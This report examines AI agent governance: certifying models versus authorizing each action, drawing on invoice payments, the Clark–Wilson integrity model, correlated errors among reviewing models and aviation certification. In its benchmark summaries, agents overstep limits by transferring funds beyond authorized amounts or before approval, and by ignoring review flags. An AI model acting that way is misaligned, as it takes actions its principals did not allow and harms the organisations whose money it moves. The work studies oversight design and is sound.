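# Authorizing individual actions versus certifying models in the governance of AI agents

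## The question and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, rather than only producing text. An organisation can control an agent by examining the underlying model beforehand and approving it for some kind of work, or by requiring permission for each consequential action the model then tries to take. Because approval takes effort only once and permission takes effort every time, organisations are constantly tempted to let the approval replace the permissions. The question is whether that is ever safe. Companies and governments faced versions of this choice in bookkeeping, aviation and medicine long before AI agents existed.

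### One invoice

Suppose a company pays 3,000 supplier invoices a month. It tests an AI model on old invoices, likes the results, and approves the model for paying suppliers. Some weeks later, the agent built on that model proposes to pay a furniture supplier's $12,000 invoice for forty chairs.

The company knows from its tests how often the model misreads a total or matches a bill to the wrong order. It does not know whether these forty chairs arrived, whether the account number on the invoice belongs to the supplier, or whether a colleague paid the same bill last week. More testing would not have helped, because these facts did not exist yet when the company ran the tests. If the model gets 99.5% of invoices right, it still makes about fifteen wrong payments a month, and the company cannot tell from that figure which ones they are.

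GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how federal agencies traditionally checked each payment before making it. Staff compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice. The official who authorized the payment then had to determine that the law permitted it, that funds were available, that the goods had arrived and matched the order, that the right people had approved the purchase, and that the quantities, prices and sums were correct.

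A good model might look all this up for itself, since the receiving report sits in a database that the agent can query. But then the company depends on the agent to check every invoice, and has tested only that it usually does. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors to their causes, describes such a case. An agent handled a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The amount matched the purchase order, so the agent concluded that the three documents agreed. However, the purchase-order record listed procurement approval as pending, and the supplier's record was flagged for procurement review. The agent had both records but ignored these warnings because its written procedure still contained an old threshold, while company policy now required a review above $25,000. No test of the model before the policy changed would have revealed this error.

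Current models also make plainer mistakes. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four of them (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) on fifty simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. They fully completed between 34% and 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. In five of its eight attempts at one equipment-financing task, Opus paid suppliers the full outstanding balance instead of the authorized instalments, overpaying by $21,320. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised.

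*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the question about double payment. It gave fifteen open-weight models an ambiguous reply about whether an operation had gone through. In 235 of 310 such episodes, the agent neither found out what had happened nor retried successfully. These rates will probably improve, so the case for checking each payment should not rely on them too heavily. But even a very good model would have a problem with the missing chairs if nobody had recorded that they were missing.

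### Certifying, authorizing and enforcing

In this report, an *action* is one operation with an effect outside the model, defined by its type, target and details. Paying a particular supplier $12,000 into a particular account for a particular invoice is an action, and changing the account number would make it a different action. "Paying suppliers" is too general to count as one. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a model's text becomes a decision only when a planning component adopts it, and an action only when that decision leads to a call to a tool that can change something.

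*Certification* is a judgement made in advance that a design, procedure or model is fit for a stated range of uses. The company's approval of its model is a certification, even if the company calls it something else. It applies only under certain *operating conditions*, meaning the inputs, tools, settings and limits under which the company granted it. These might be invoices in English, from suppliers already on file, with access to the receiving records. The range of uses can be narrow, and *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of delegating to agents, argues that it should be, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for them.

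*Authorization* is a decision that one particular action may go ahead. It binds only if the action must pass through an *enforcement point*, a component outside the model that can refuse it. In the example, this would be the payment system, set up to release no money without a valid authorization. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu warn that organisations commonly assume a system will enforce a rule because someone has configured it there.

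Authorization differs from *authentication*, which establishes who is asking, though people often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate because either can fail without the other. The payment system can verify that a request comes from the company's own agent even when the chairs are missing. The US standards institute NIST also distinguishes them. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action, which suggests that there was no agreed answer in February 2026.

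The other distinction is between capability, what a system can do, and authority, what it has the right to do. Bucci and Lu point out that a system can perform a task accurately and still exceed its authority. In one of Rupawalla's examples, Gemini read that an approval request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. In another attempt, which required the same skill, it waited for the approval before transferring the same amount. Across nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for compliance with the approval rule, agents broke the rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they went ahead with a transaction. None of the 41 were Grok's, although Grok had the lowest or joint lowest completion rate in both halves of the benchmark. A certificate based on completion rates would therefore have been a poor guide to which models respected approvals.

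A program can authorize each payment by applying a rule, so no human has to click "approve" 3,000 times a month. It would pay for the chairs if the receiving report shows forty of them, the account number matches the supplier file, and the invoice number does not appear among past payments. In 2000, GAO predicted that with full automation a system would verify receipt for every invoice before payment, and that agencies would need samples only to check that the system worked.

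The distinction matters because much of the case against authorizing each action is an objection to having a human approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that humans cannot approve every step once agents carry out long sequences of them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, opposes rules that would require such approval because they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Both points can be right, and the evidence on how people behave when software keeps asking them for permission is not encouraging, but neither point applies to a program that checks every payment.

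A person can also give a *class permission*, a single authorization made in advance for every action of a defined kind within set limits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. The company in the example might let its agent pay any bill under $200 from a supplier already on file. Class permissions are easy to confuse with certification, but they apply to actions rather than models, and something still has to establish that each payment falls inside the class.

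### Three views

Some people think that a good enough certificate suffices for a bounded use. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, come closest to this view, though they describe certification as a complement to run-time controls. They propose a "Trust Certificate" that ties one version of an agent to a defined set of permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties and regulations. At the certificate's highest level, the agent acts on its own inside those bounds and reports afterwards. They argue partly from the faults that testing can find before any harm occurs. At a Vietnamese bank they ran a money-laundering screening agent in shadow mode, and it missed two matches against a UN sanctions list. A simulation then exposed the cause, a misconfigured rule that stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. A customer-by-customer check built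 on the same rule would also have missed both matches. They add that human gates create bottlenecks and hand the work to reviewers who may not know the field. The view that a certificate suffices is a serious one for small, routine, recoverable payments, because there is little reason to check each payment if the checks hardly ever catch anything.

The opposite view is that institutions should govern actions and leave the agent alone. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues that institutions control doctors, judges and financial officers by demanding evidence at the point of action, and have never done so by monitoring how they think. Whether a build passed its tests or a licence is still valid is recorded in some outside system, and watching the agent can't reveal it. So the agent may plan as it likes but cannot itself execute high-risk actions. It has to collect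 signed statements from independent sources, and a fixed rule determines whether the action goes ahead. On this view it hardly matters which model proposed to pay for the chairs, or how well it did in tests, provided the warehouse confirms that they arrived. I think the essay's own prescription example weakens the analogy with human professions, because one of the required statements is a valid licence, which certifies the person. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass.

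The third view is that the two methods do different jobs and neither can replace the other. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) uses test evidence to determine how much authority an agent has, while an enforcement point still checks every consequential action against that authority. The authority shrinks when conditions drift away from the tested ones. If the company in the example swapped in a new model, the agent might be limited to recommending payments instead of paying invoices until someone had tested it again. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives a reason for keeping the certificate. It traces one action through its own checks and acknowledges that every step would run identically for an agent with a component replaced the day before. Accountants have long combined the two methods, using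 certified procedures for changing the books (well-formed transactions) and requiring different people to set up and release a payment (separation of duties). Combining them requires running both systems, and Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

### What would count as standing in

Certification substitutes for authorization if the company can drop the check on each action without materially increasing harm or losing accountability. Automating or postponing the check does not count as dropping it.

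The fair comparison for harm is with the check as it really works. If a tired clerk approves everything, removing the clerk costs nothing, though that is hardly a point in the certificate's favour. Federal payment offices have a usable version of the calculation. By 2000, GAO reports, certifying officers could not possibly review every invoice, and oversight had largely moved from single transactions to the systems that processed them. Agencies could examine a random sample of small invoices, at that time those under $2,500, on one condition:

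cost of examining the sample + expected losses on unexamined invoices < cost of examining every invoice

Suppose there are 10,000 small invoices, each costs $4 to examine, and each faulty one that goes unexamined loses $200 on average. Examining them all costs $40,000. Examining only 500 costs $2,000, and if 1% of the other 9,500 are faulty, the losses are $19,000, for a total of $21,000. If 2% are faulty, the two approaches cost the same. If 10% are faulty, the losses alone are $190,000.

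This precedent depends mainly on the error rate, which agencies estimated by examining real payments. It therefore supports certification less than it first appears to, since agencies replaced the full check with a sample of actions, not with a test of the system alone. An average error rate can also hide a rare, enormous loss, which is one reason to cap the size of invoices. Under "fast pay", a procedure for paying first and verifying delivery later, agencies could pay invoices of up to $25,000, but only to suppliers in good standing who had agreed to repair or replace faulty goods. More recently, the emphasis has moved towards stopping bad payments before they are made. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to prioritise preventive controls.

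Accountability needs separate treatment because a company can lose it without losing money. Federal payment law settles in advance who is responsible for a payment, even one that nobody examined. Under the statute published by GovInfo, the official who certifies a payment is responsible for its legality and arithmetic, and must repay it if an inaccurate certificate made it improper. A companion provision, also on GovInfo, lets agencies use sampling where it saves money and limits the liability of officials who rely on it in good faith. In a later letter, GAO says that officials must have reason to believe automated controls work, and that their legal liability for the payment stays the same.

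This is much less settled for AI agents. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) recounts how an investor asked an assistant to find open restaurant tables and ended up with a booking and a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, notes that California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. That law helps the person charged the fee, but the company with the forty missing chairs cannot use it to determine which employee was responsible for the payment or whether its records will show why the money went out. If the company drops the check and cannot answer those two questions, its certificate is not a substitute for authorization, even in a year when every payment was correct.

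## The Clark–Wilson model: certified procedures, checked executions

Bookkeepers long ago developed methods for tracing who was responsible for a payment and why it was made. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these methods into rules for software. Until then, computer security research had mostly served the US military, which wanted to keep secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about wrong changes to their records, including changes by employees authorized to use the system. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, together with the objections of 38 specialists who had spent three days on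 it in October 1987.

### Bookkeeping turned into rules

In double-entry bookkeeping, every change to the books has two halves that must match. When the company pays $12,000 for its forty chairs, it reduces both its cash and what it owes to suppliers by that amount. If a clerk enters only one half, the mismatch shows up when someone balances the books. Clark and Wilson wanted software to allow changes only through procedures that keep the records consistent in this way, and they called such a change a *well-formed transaction*.

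In Clark and Wilson's example, a purchase has four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that does not exist and then pay it, and the books will balance even though they are wrong. Under *separation of duties*, a different person does each step, so the records should match what is in the warehouse unless some of those people conspire.

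To express both ideas in software, Clark and Wilson sorted everything in the system into data and procedures. *Constrained data items* are the records the company must protect, such as the ledger and the supplier file. *Unconstrained data items* are all other data, including whatever arrives from outside. *Transformation procedures* are the only programs that may change the protected records. *Integrity verification procedures* check that those records are in order at a given moment. Nine rules connect these data and procedures. People must judge whether a system meets the five certification (C) rules, and the computer applies the four enforcement (E) rules.

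| Rule | What it requires | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must establish that the protected records are valid when they run. | An accountant balances the ledger and compares the stock list with the warehouse. |
| C2 | A transformation procedure must turn valid records into valid records. The certifier lists the records for which this holds. | "Pay invoice" has a certificate for the supplier accounts but not for payroll. |
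| C3 | The list of who may run what must separate duties. | Nobody who records deliveries can release payments. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did, and nobody can alter old entries. | The log shows who paid for the chairs and when. |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in outside data must make a valid change or none, whatever the data. | "Enter invoice" rejects a bill with no order number. |
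| E1 | The system lets only certified procedures change protected records, and only the records on their certificates. | Nobody can open the ledger and type over a figure. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of triples, each joining a user, a procedure and a set of records, and refuses every other execution. | One clerk may run "pay invoice" on furniture accounts. |
| E3 | The system authenticates each user who tries to run a procedure. | The clerk logs in. |
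| E4 | Only someone who may certify a procedure can change the lists attached to it, and that person may not run it. | The programmer who approved "pay invoice" cannot pay anyone with it. |

Each version of a procedure needs certification only once, but enforcement happens at every execution. When the clerk tries to pay for the chairs, the system looks for a triple that joins this clerk, this procedure and these accounts. If it finds none, it refuses the payment, even though the "pay invoice" procedure is certified.

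An advocate of certificates could rightly reply that the triple is only a class permission, which lets the clerk pay any furniture invoice whether or not the chairs arrived. The "pay invoice" procedure compares the invoice with the receiving report, and the company trusts that procedure because someone certified it. But the procedure repeats this check for every invoice, using that day's records, so certifying it is quite different from certifying the agent that proposes the payments.

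Clark and Wilson considered certification complex and prone to error, and thought it had to be repeated after every change to a program, so they made it a research goal to shift as much of the burden as possible to enforcement. The workshop's working groups mostly sympathised. One thought that computers might in time enforce two of the C rules. Another, which studied assurance (the grounds for trusting a system), said that building a mechanism for the E rules was a solved problem; its doubts were about the C rules. With a language model, a new version from the vendor, an edited prompt or an extra tool would each count as a change to the program, so the company would have to recertify often.

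Clark and Wilson acknowledged to the workshop that enforcement depends on people setting up rather complex lists, and they wanted an incorrect list to block actions by default rather than permit them.

### Why the records should stay valid

The rules are based on a proof by induction. S₀ is the state of the records at the start, and S₁, S₂ and so on are their states after each successive procedure has run.

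1. A verification procedure establishes that S₀ is valid (C1).
2. Only certified procedures can change the records (E1).
3. A certified procedure that starts from valid records leaves valid records (C2, and C5 where it takes in outside data).
4. So S₁ is valid, therefore S₂ is valid, and so on up to Sₙ for any n.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to inspect the records after each change, but the proof depends on several assumptions. Procedures must run one at a time, or with the same effect as if they did, because the books are out of balance halfway through a payment. Nobody may bypass the procedures to change the records, for instance with an administrator's tools. The certifiers must also have been right about every procedure.

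The assurance group was more worried about the word "valid". It pointed out that if "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts while keeping them balanced. The group also doubted that a sequence of well-formed transactions is always well formed as a whole. Suppose the furniture budget is $50,000 and the company pays five invoices of $12,000, each with a matching order and delivery. Each payment is well formed, but together they exceed the budget by $10,000. The company can prevent this by making the running total a protected record and counting the books as valid only while the total is within budget, which amounts to an aggregate limit. But someone has to think of the limit beforehand, and the proof doesn't help with that.

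Clark and Wilson also wanted regular checks in addition to the proof. In theory, the verification procedure needs to run only once, and a system with no data would pass. They still wanted it to run periodically, just as firms with good controls balance their books every year, and they agreed with a commentator that the practical reason is distrust of the other rules. They also wanted verification to compare the records with the world. The working group on that subject gave the example of counting the items in a storeroom's bins. A similar count would eventually show that the company had paid for forty chairs it didn't have.

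### A language model as the procedure

Clark and Wilson later thought "framework" might be a better word than "model" for their work. A language model could fill several roles in this framework, the most ambitious being the transformation procedure. The company would replace its "pay invoice" procedure with the language model, which would read the bill, change the ledger and send the money.

Rule C5 then requires a valid change or no change for every possible invoice, including a bad scan, a bill in Hungarian, and a bill with a notice in the footer that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. The company's tests showed 99.5% success on the kind of invoice it used to receive, but C5 is not defined in terms of success rates.

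The main obstacle to certifying a language model is that nobody can read it and see what it will do with an unfamiliar invoice. Randomness is a lesser problem, because engineers can largely remove it by fixing the model's settings. The workshop's group on granularity wanted procedures small enough for their intent to be obvious. Unlike twenty lines of code that compare two account numbers, a model's billions of numerical parameters do not meet that standard.

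Perhaps C5 is too strict, since certifiers in 1987 could not prove much about ordinary large programs either. Clark and Wilson told the workshop that by "certified" they meant only that someone had used an acceptable procedure to assure that a program worked, and that they intended to admit a broad range of techniques. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) summarises a second workshop, held in January 1989. There, Robert Jueneman of Computer Sciences Corporation went further, arguing that the integrity of a process is a matter of probability and has meaning only relative to a stated range of inputs and the rules for validating them. The working group on models found no proposed integrity model completely satisfactory, and participants opposed writing official evaluation criteria so early. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) later relaxed the framework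 in a version called CW-lite, which does not require a formal proof of everything a procedure does and concentrates on filtering untrusted data where it enters. A defender of certificates can therefore fairly argue that a well-tested language model, limited to English invoices from known suppliers, meets the standard that people apply in practice.

A tested error rate cannot replace C2 and C5 in the induction, which requires every payment to leave the records valid. If each payment does so with probability q, and errors are independent, then n payments all do so with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.995 and 3,000 payments a month, that is about three in ten million. To have a 99% chance of a month without a bad entry, the company would need an error rate of about one in 300,000, which would take a very large test to demonstrate. After the first bad entry, the proof guarantees nothing about later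 records until someone finds and corrects the mistake. A tested error rate is still useful for estimating losses.

A language model can meet C5 in some special cases. If it has only a few possible inputs, testers can try them all. A model that assigns expense codes to 200 standard descriptions could pass this way, though the company could then replace it with a table of the 200 answers. A more useful case is a task in which every possible output is acceptable. Suppose the model only chooses the order in which approved invoices go out, and ordinary software ensures that each goes out exactly once. No order can then make the ledger invalid. Only the surrounding software needs the certificate, so the company can replace the language model without certifying anything again.

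### A language model as a user or a source of data

The company could instead treat the language model as a user, with an account and an entry in the list of triples. To pay the furniture bill, the agent calls "pay invoice", which is ordinary software. The procedure takes the account number from the supplier file and the quantity from the receiving report, finds that no chairs have arrived, and rejects the payment. The agent cannot enter an account number or an amount. A procedure that reads the amount from an approved schedule would also have prevented the overpayments to equipment suppliers in Rupawalla's banking tests.

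The agent would still choose among permitted payments. It could pay a valid bill three weeks early, or pay a supplier during a dispute that nobody had recorded. The agent would also depend on the procedure being up to date. If the outdated review threshold in the *TRACE* case had been part of a certified procedure, the procedure would have applied it to every invoice until someone noticed and certified a new version.

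The language model could have the smaller role of only reading bills. It turns a scanned bill into a supplier name, an invoice number, a quantity and a total, and the company treats these as unconstrained data. An ordinary program then validates or rejects them. If the model reads forty chairs as forty-six, the quantity doesn't match the order, and the program rejects the bill. A misread invoice number is more dangerous. Suppose the company has already paid invoice 1007, a second copy arrives, and the model reads its number as 1001. A search for earlier payments of invoice 1001 finds nothing, so the company pays twice unless the program also checks whether the company has already paid for everything on that order.

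Validation therefore depends on an independent record to compare against. If a model is asked whether a supplier's letter cancels an order, and nobody has recorded the answer elsewhere, the program can check only that the reply has the right form. Clark and Wilson saw a similar limit in their framework, which they thought might be most effective where there is an external reality to check against. They gave forecasts as a case where there is none until the forecast period has passed.

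An agent can be both a user and a source of data, and the Clark–Wilson framework does not require anyone to certify the agent's language model in either role.

### Nobody certified the clerk

Human clerks misread invoices, as language models do, and no company ever certified a clerk for every possible invoice. The Clark–Wilson model requires that kind of certification for the procedures that change records, a role it never gave to clerks. Clark and Wilson counted whatever a user types at a keyboard as unconstrained data, because it could be anything, and they let users change the records only through procedures. An agent with the same restrictions gets as much trust as a clerk. Using the language model as the procedure would give it more trust than any clerk had, so it is fair to require certification in that case.

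The objection is stronger against anyone who would deny agents access to the accounts until someone can certify their behaviour. Clark and Wilson designed their rules for users whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, and to that extent their model supports Salfeld-Nebgen's case for governing actions.

However, companies do interview clerks, train them and check their references before adding them to the list, and rule C3 requires someone to certify that list. Testing a language model can similarly help a company decide which triples to grant. But a clerk who commits fraud may also lose their job or go to prison. Separation of duties relies heavily on this deterrent, which testing a model does not provide.

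### Separating duties between copies of one model

Clark and Wilson consider the separation between creating a procedure and running it the most basic one, so their rule E4 bars anyone who can certify a procedure from running it. Without this rule, a programmer could make "pay invoice" send every hundredth payment to a friend, certify the change, and then run it. Agents that write software make it easy to defeat the purpose of E4 by accident. Suppose a coding agent maintains "pay invoice" and certifies its own changes, while a payments agent runs the procedure. The agents have separate accounts, so the company appears to comply, even if both use the same language model.

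Clark and Wilson had already faced the human form of this problem when they asked, in their comments to the workshop, how a computer could tell whether two registered users were the same person. Their only answer was more separation of duties, requiring two people to register each user. They insisted that the rules must refer to people because people, not processes, commit fraud. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies separation of duties to an agent's memory by requiring two principals on separate authenticated channels or in separate administrative domains.

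The workshop also ranked ways of separating duties from weakest to strongest. It put having two people perform the same operation near the bottom, and giving different tasks to people whose motives conflict near the top. For example, the warehouse worker who counts the chairs has no reason to help the clerk who pays for them, and may get the blame if the stock is short.

All of this assumes that the people involved do not collude. Auditors usually state this assumption when they approve a system. Clark and Wilson admitted that it might seem risky, but they thought the method had proved very effective against fraud. Collusion is difficult to arrange because an employee has to find a partner, trust that partner and share the money. A firm can make it harder by choosing approvers at random.

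Two copies of a language model can make the same mistake without colluding. If a false notice about a new bank account leads the paying agent to send money there, it will probably lead an approving agent built on the same model to approve the payment. Choosing the approver at random from twenty identical copies doesn't reduce this risk.

#### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad invoices and their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad invoices get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the bad invoices that the first missed, 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% get past both, which is twelve times as many.

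Each reviewer has the same individual score in both cases, so testing them separately cannot reveal the difference. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) therefore treats independence as a property of a pair, and proposes dividing the rate at which errors escape both parties by the rate expected if the two were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and in this example the ratio is 12.

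Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 5% and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. In one study, fifteen open-weight models judged the same claims, and the average correlation between different models' errors was 0.25. If the same correlation held for invoices, both reviewers would miss about 1.4%. The second would therefore miss 29% of what the first missed, so 60% would be a pessimistic figure for two different models like these.

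It may be optimistic for two copies of one model. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites companion work in which one instance of a model handed its work to another, and both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. If two reviewers each have a 5% miss rate, a 90% overlap means that both miss about 4.7%, so the second catches almost nothing that the first missed. The handoff probably raised the overlap, because the second instance started from the first's mistakes. But an approving agent that works from the paying agent's summary also starts from that agent's mistakes.

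Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also took readings from inside the models. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 within a model family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models also mattered, and it varied a lot.

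Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, even when they come from different developers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Unlike the 60% in the invoice example, this figure does not measure how often the second model errs when the first does.

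Adding more reviewers has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people, so some of these shared errors may come from reading ambiguous sentences the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

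People are not fully independent either. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators across three datasets were 4.0 to 5.8 votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The gap was wider for forecasting in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

#### Different evidence

A second model can still be worth using. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program and tended to fail on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 versions passed an entry test. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet grouping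 the versions in threes and taking a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in thirty programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the other developer's model, so the improvement may have come from that model being a better reviewer.

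Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two agents with the same vague payment policy are likely to misread it in the same place. The problem is worse for a reviewer with no specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code checks it against itself rather than against what it was meant to do.

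In 1987, the assurance group suspected that verification procedures had a similar weakness, because a programmer would probably write each one as a mirror image of the procedure it checks. The group reasoned that most errors in specifications are omissions, so the same case might be missing from both procedures and the second check might be an illusion. *Bounded Loops* raises the same worry about models that write both a program and its checker. It suggests recording which model wrote a checker, so that a company can flag cases where the same model wrote both, as it would a conflict of interest.

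A second model that rereads the invoice for the forty chairs is therefore a weak approver. The receiving report is a much better check because it comes from a person who looked for the chairs, and an ordinary program can compare it with the invoice. Ghanem argues that such programs restore independence only for the kinds of error they cover. For example, a program that compares quantities will approve forty broken chairs if the policy doesn't cover their condition. Ghanem leaves people to decide what the policy should require.

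## Aircraft and radio: approving a type and permitting each use

Clark and Wilson wanted people to certify a procedure once and a computer to check every execution of it. Regulators face a similar choice when a factory makes hundreds of copies of one machine. Under *type approval*, the regulator certifies a design, and the approval covers every unit that matches it. Aviation authorities adopted type approval but kept requiring checks before flights. Radio authorities used it to let people transmit without requesting permission each time. In 2020, however, the United States opened a band where the most powerful approved equipment must get permission every day.

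### The first approved types

Britain began regulating civil flying on 1 May 1919, according to *Certificates of Airworthiness* (1930), a paper read to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Under the *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (The London Gazette, 1919), the maker of a new passenger aircraft presented one example, the "type aircraft", and paid five guineas. The government had to approve its design, workmanship and materials, and the aircraft had to show in flying trials that it was safe for its purpose. The maker's own employees then inspected each later aircraft of the type, and a certificate for one that matched the type aircraft cost one guinea. The government could re-inspect the employees' work and, if it was poor, refuse the maker further certificates for that type.

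From the beginning, British type approval spared the maker repeated examinations of the design but still required the airline to have each aircraft checked in use. On every day that an aircraft carried passengers, a licensed person other than the pilot had to inspect it and sign a certificate that it was fit for the proposed flights. The pilot then had to confirm before each flight that the aircraft was in satisfactory condition and not overloaded.

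The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness. The Secretary could demand the design calculations, accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, and rate an aircraft again when new information came in.

Type approval was optional under the first American regulations. According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, a company that built identical aircraft "in quantities" could submit drawings and a signed stress analysis, and officials then inspected and flew one of the aircraft. Every quarter after that, the company stated under oath how many aircraft it had built and that none departed from the approved design. A company that did not apply for type approval had to put every aircraft through the same analysis and tests.

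The first certificate, dated 29 March 1927, went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane. Buhl built only a few, so the certificate can't have saved much, but other manufacturers saw the benefit. By January 1930 there were 287 approved types, according to *William P MacCracken Jr*, a biographical account from the Federal Aviation Administration, today's US regulator.

### From a design to a departure

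Suppose an airliner is due to fly from Denver to Chicago on a snowy morning. The flight needs several approvals, and each one after the first depends on facts that did not exist when officials gave the previous one.

| Approval | Who gives it | What they can find out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The FAA, for the design | Whether the design meets the safety rules |
| Production certificate | The FAA, for the manufacturer | Whether the factory can make copies that match the design |
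| Airworthiness certificate | The FAA, for one aircraft | Whether this copy matches and is in safe condition |
| Crew licences | The FAA, for each pilot | Whether this person can fly this type |
| Dispatch release | A dispatcher and the captain, for one flight | Whether today's weather, faults and airports allow this trip |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires test flights to show that a new airliner is reliable. The flights must total at least 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The type certificate includes operating limitations and normally has no expiry date.

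A few hundred hours of flying cannot establish how often very rare failures happen. The National Research Council's *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* (1998) gives the target for a safety-critical system as at most one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers have to estimate rates that low largely by analysis, which requires assumptions about how parts fail and how pilots will respond.

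Manufacturers must also fly every aircraft they build, partly to check that it handles like the prototype. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft not matching its approved design faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Such mismatches are less of a concern for a company that runs many copies of one AI model, since copies of software can be exactly alike. But the airworthiness certificate also covers condition, and two aircraft that were identical when built may be in very different condition after ten years.

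The captain needs an airline transport pilot's licence and a separate rating for this type of jet, but these don't establish whether the aircraft should leave for Chicago this morning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* require a dispatcher on the ground to specifically authorize each airline flight before it starts. A domestic flight doesn't need a new authorization after an intermediate stop of up to an hour. The dispatcher must know the weather along the route. The dispatcher's release must name another airport where the aircraft could land, unless the forecast for Chicago shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after.

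Conditions can change even after the release. No aircraft may take off with snow on its wings, and de-icing fluid protects the wings only for a limited time. If that time runs out while the aircraft queues for the runway, the crew may take off only if a check made within the five minutes before the start of take-off finds the wings clean.

The rules also allow an approved *minimum equipment list*, so that the design certificate need not be reopened for every broken instrument. The list sets out what may be out of order and under which conditions, and it counts as an approved change to the type design. Because the list is a class permission, someone must still find out which instruments are broken on a given day, and the pilot must have access to a record of them.

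The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires that the captain and the dispatcher sign the release only if both believe the flight is safe. Its *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for planning the flight, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. A private pilot on a personal trip has no dispatcher. Regulators require more when passengers have bought tickets, which suggests that the case for a second signature depends on the stakes as well as on what a certificate doesn't cover.

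Manufacturers and operators still hold most of the responsibility for safety after these certificates are issued. The National Research Council recounts a 1984 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers and operators have the duty to meet the safety rules, while the FAA polices compliance. The court barred negligence claims against the FAA over its certification of two aircraft. An airline keeps full responsibility for the airworthiness of its fleet even if it leases the aircraft and pays another company to maintain them.

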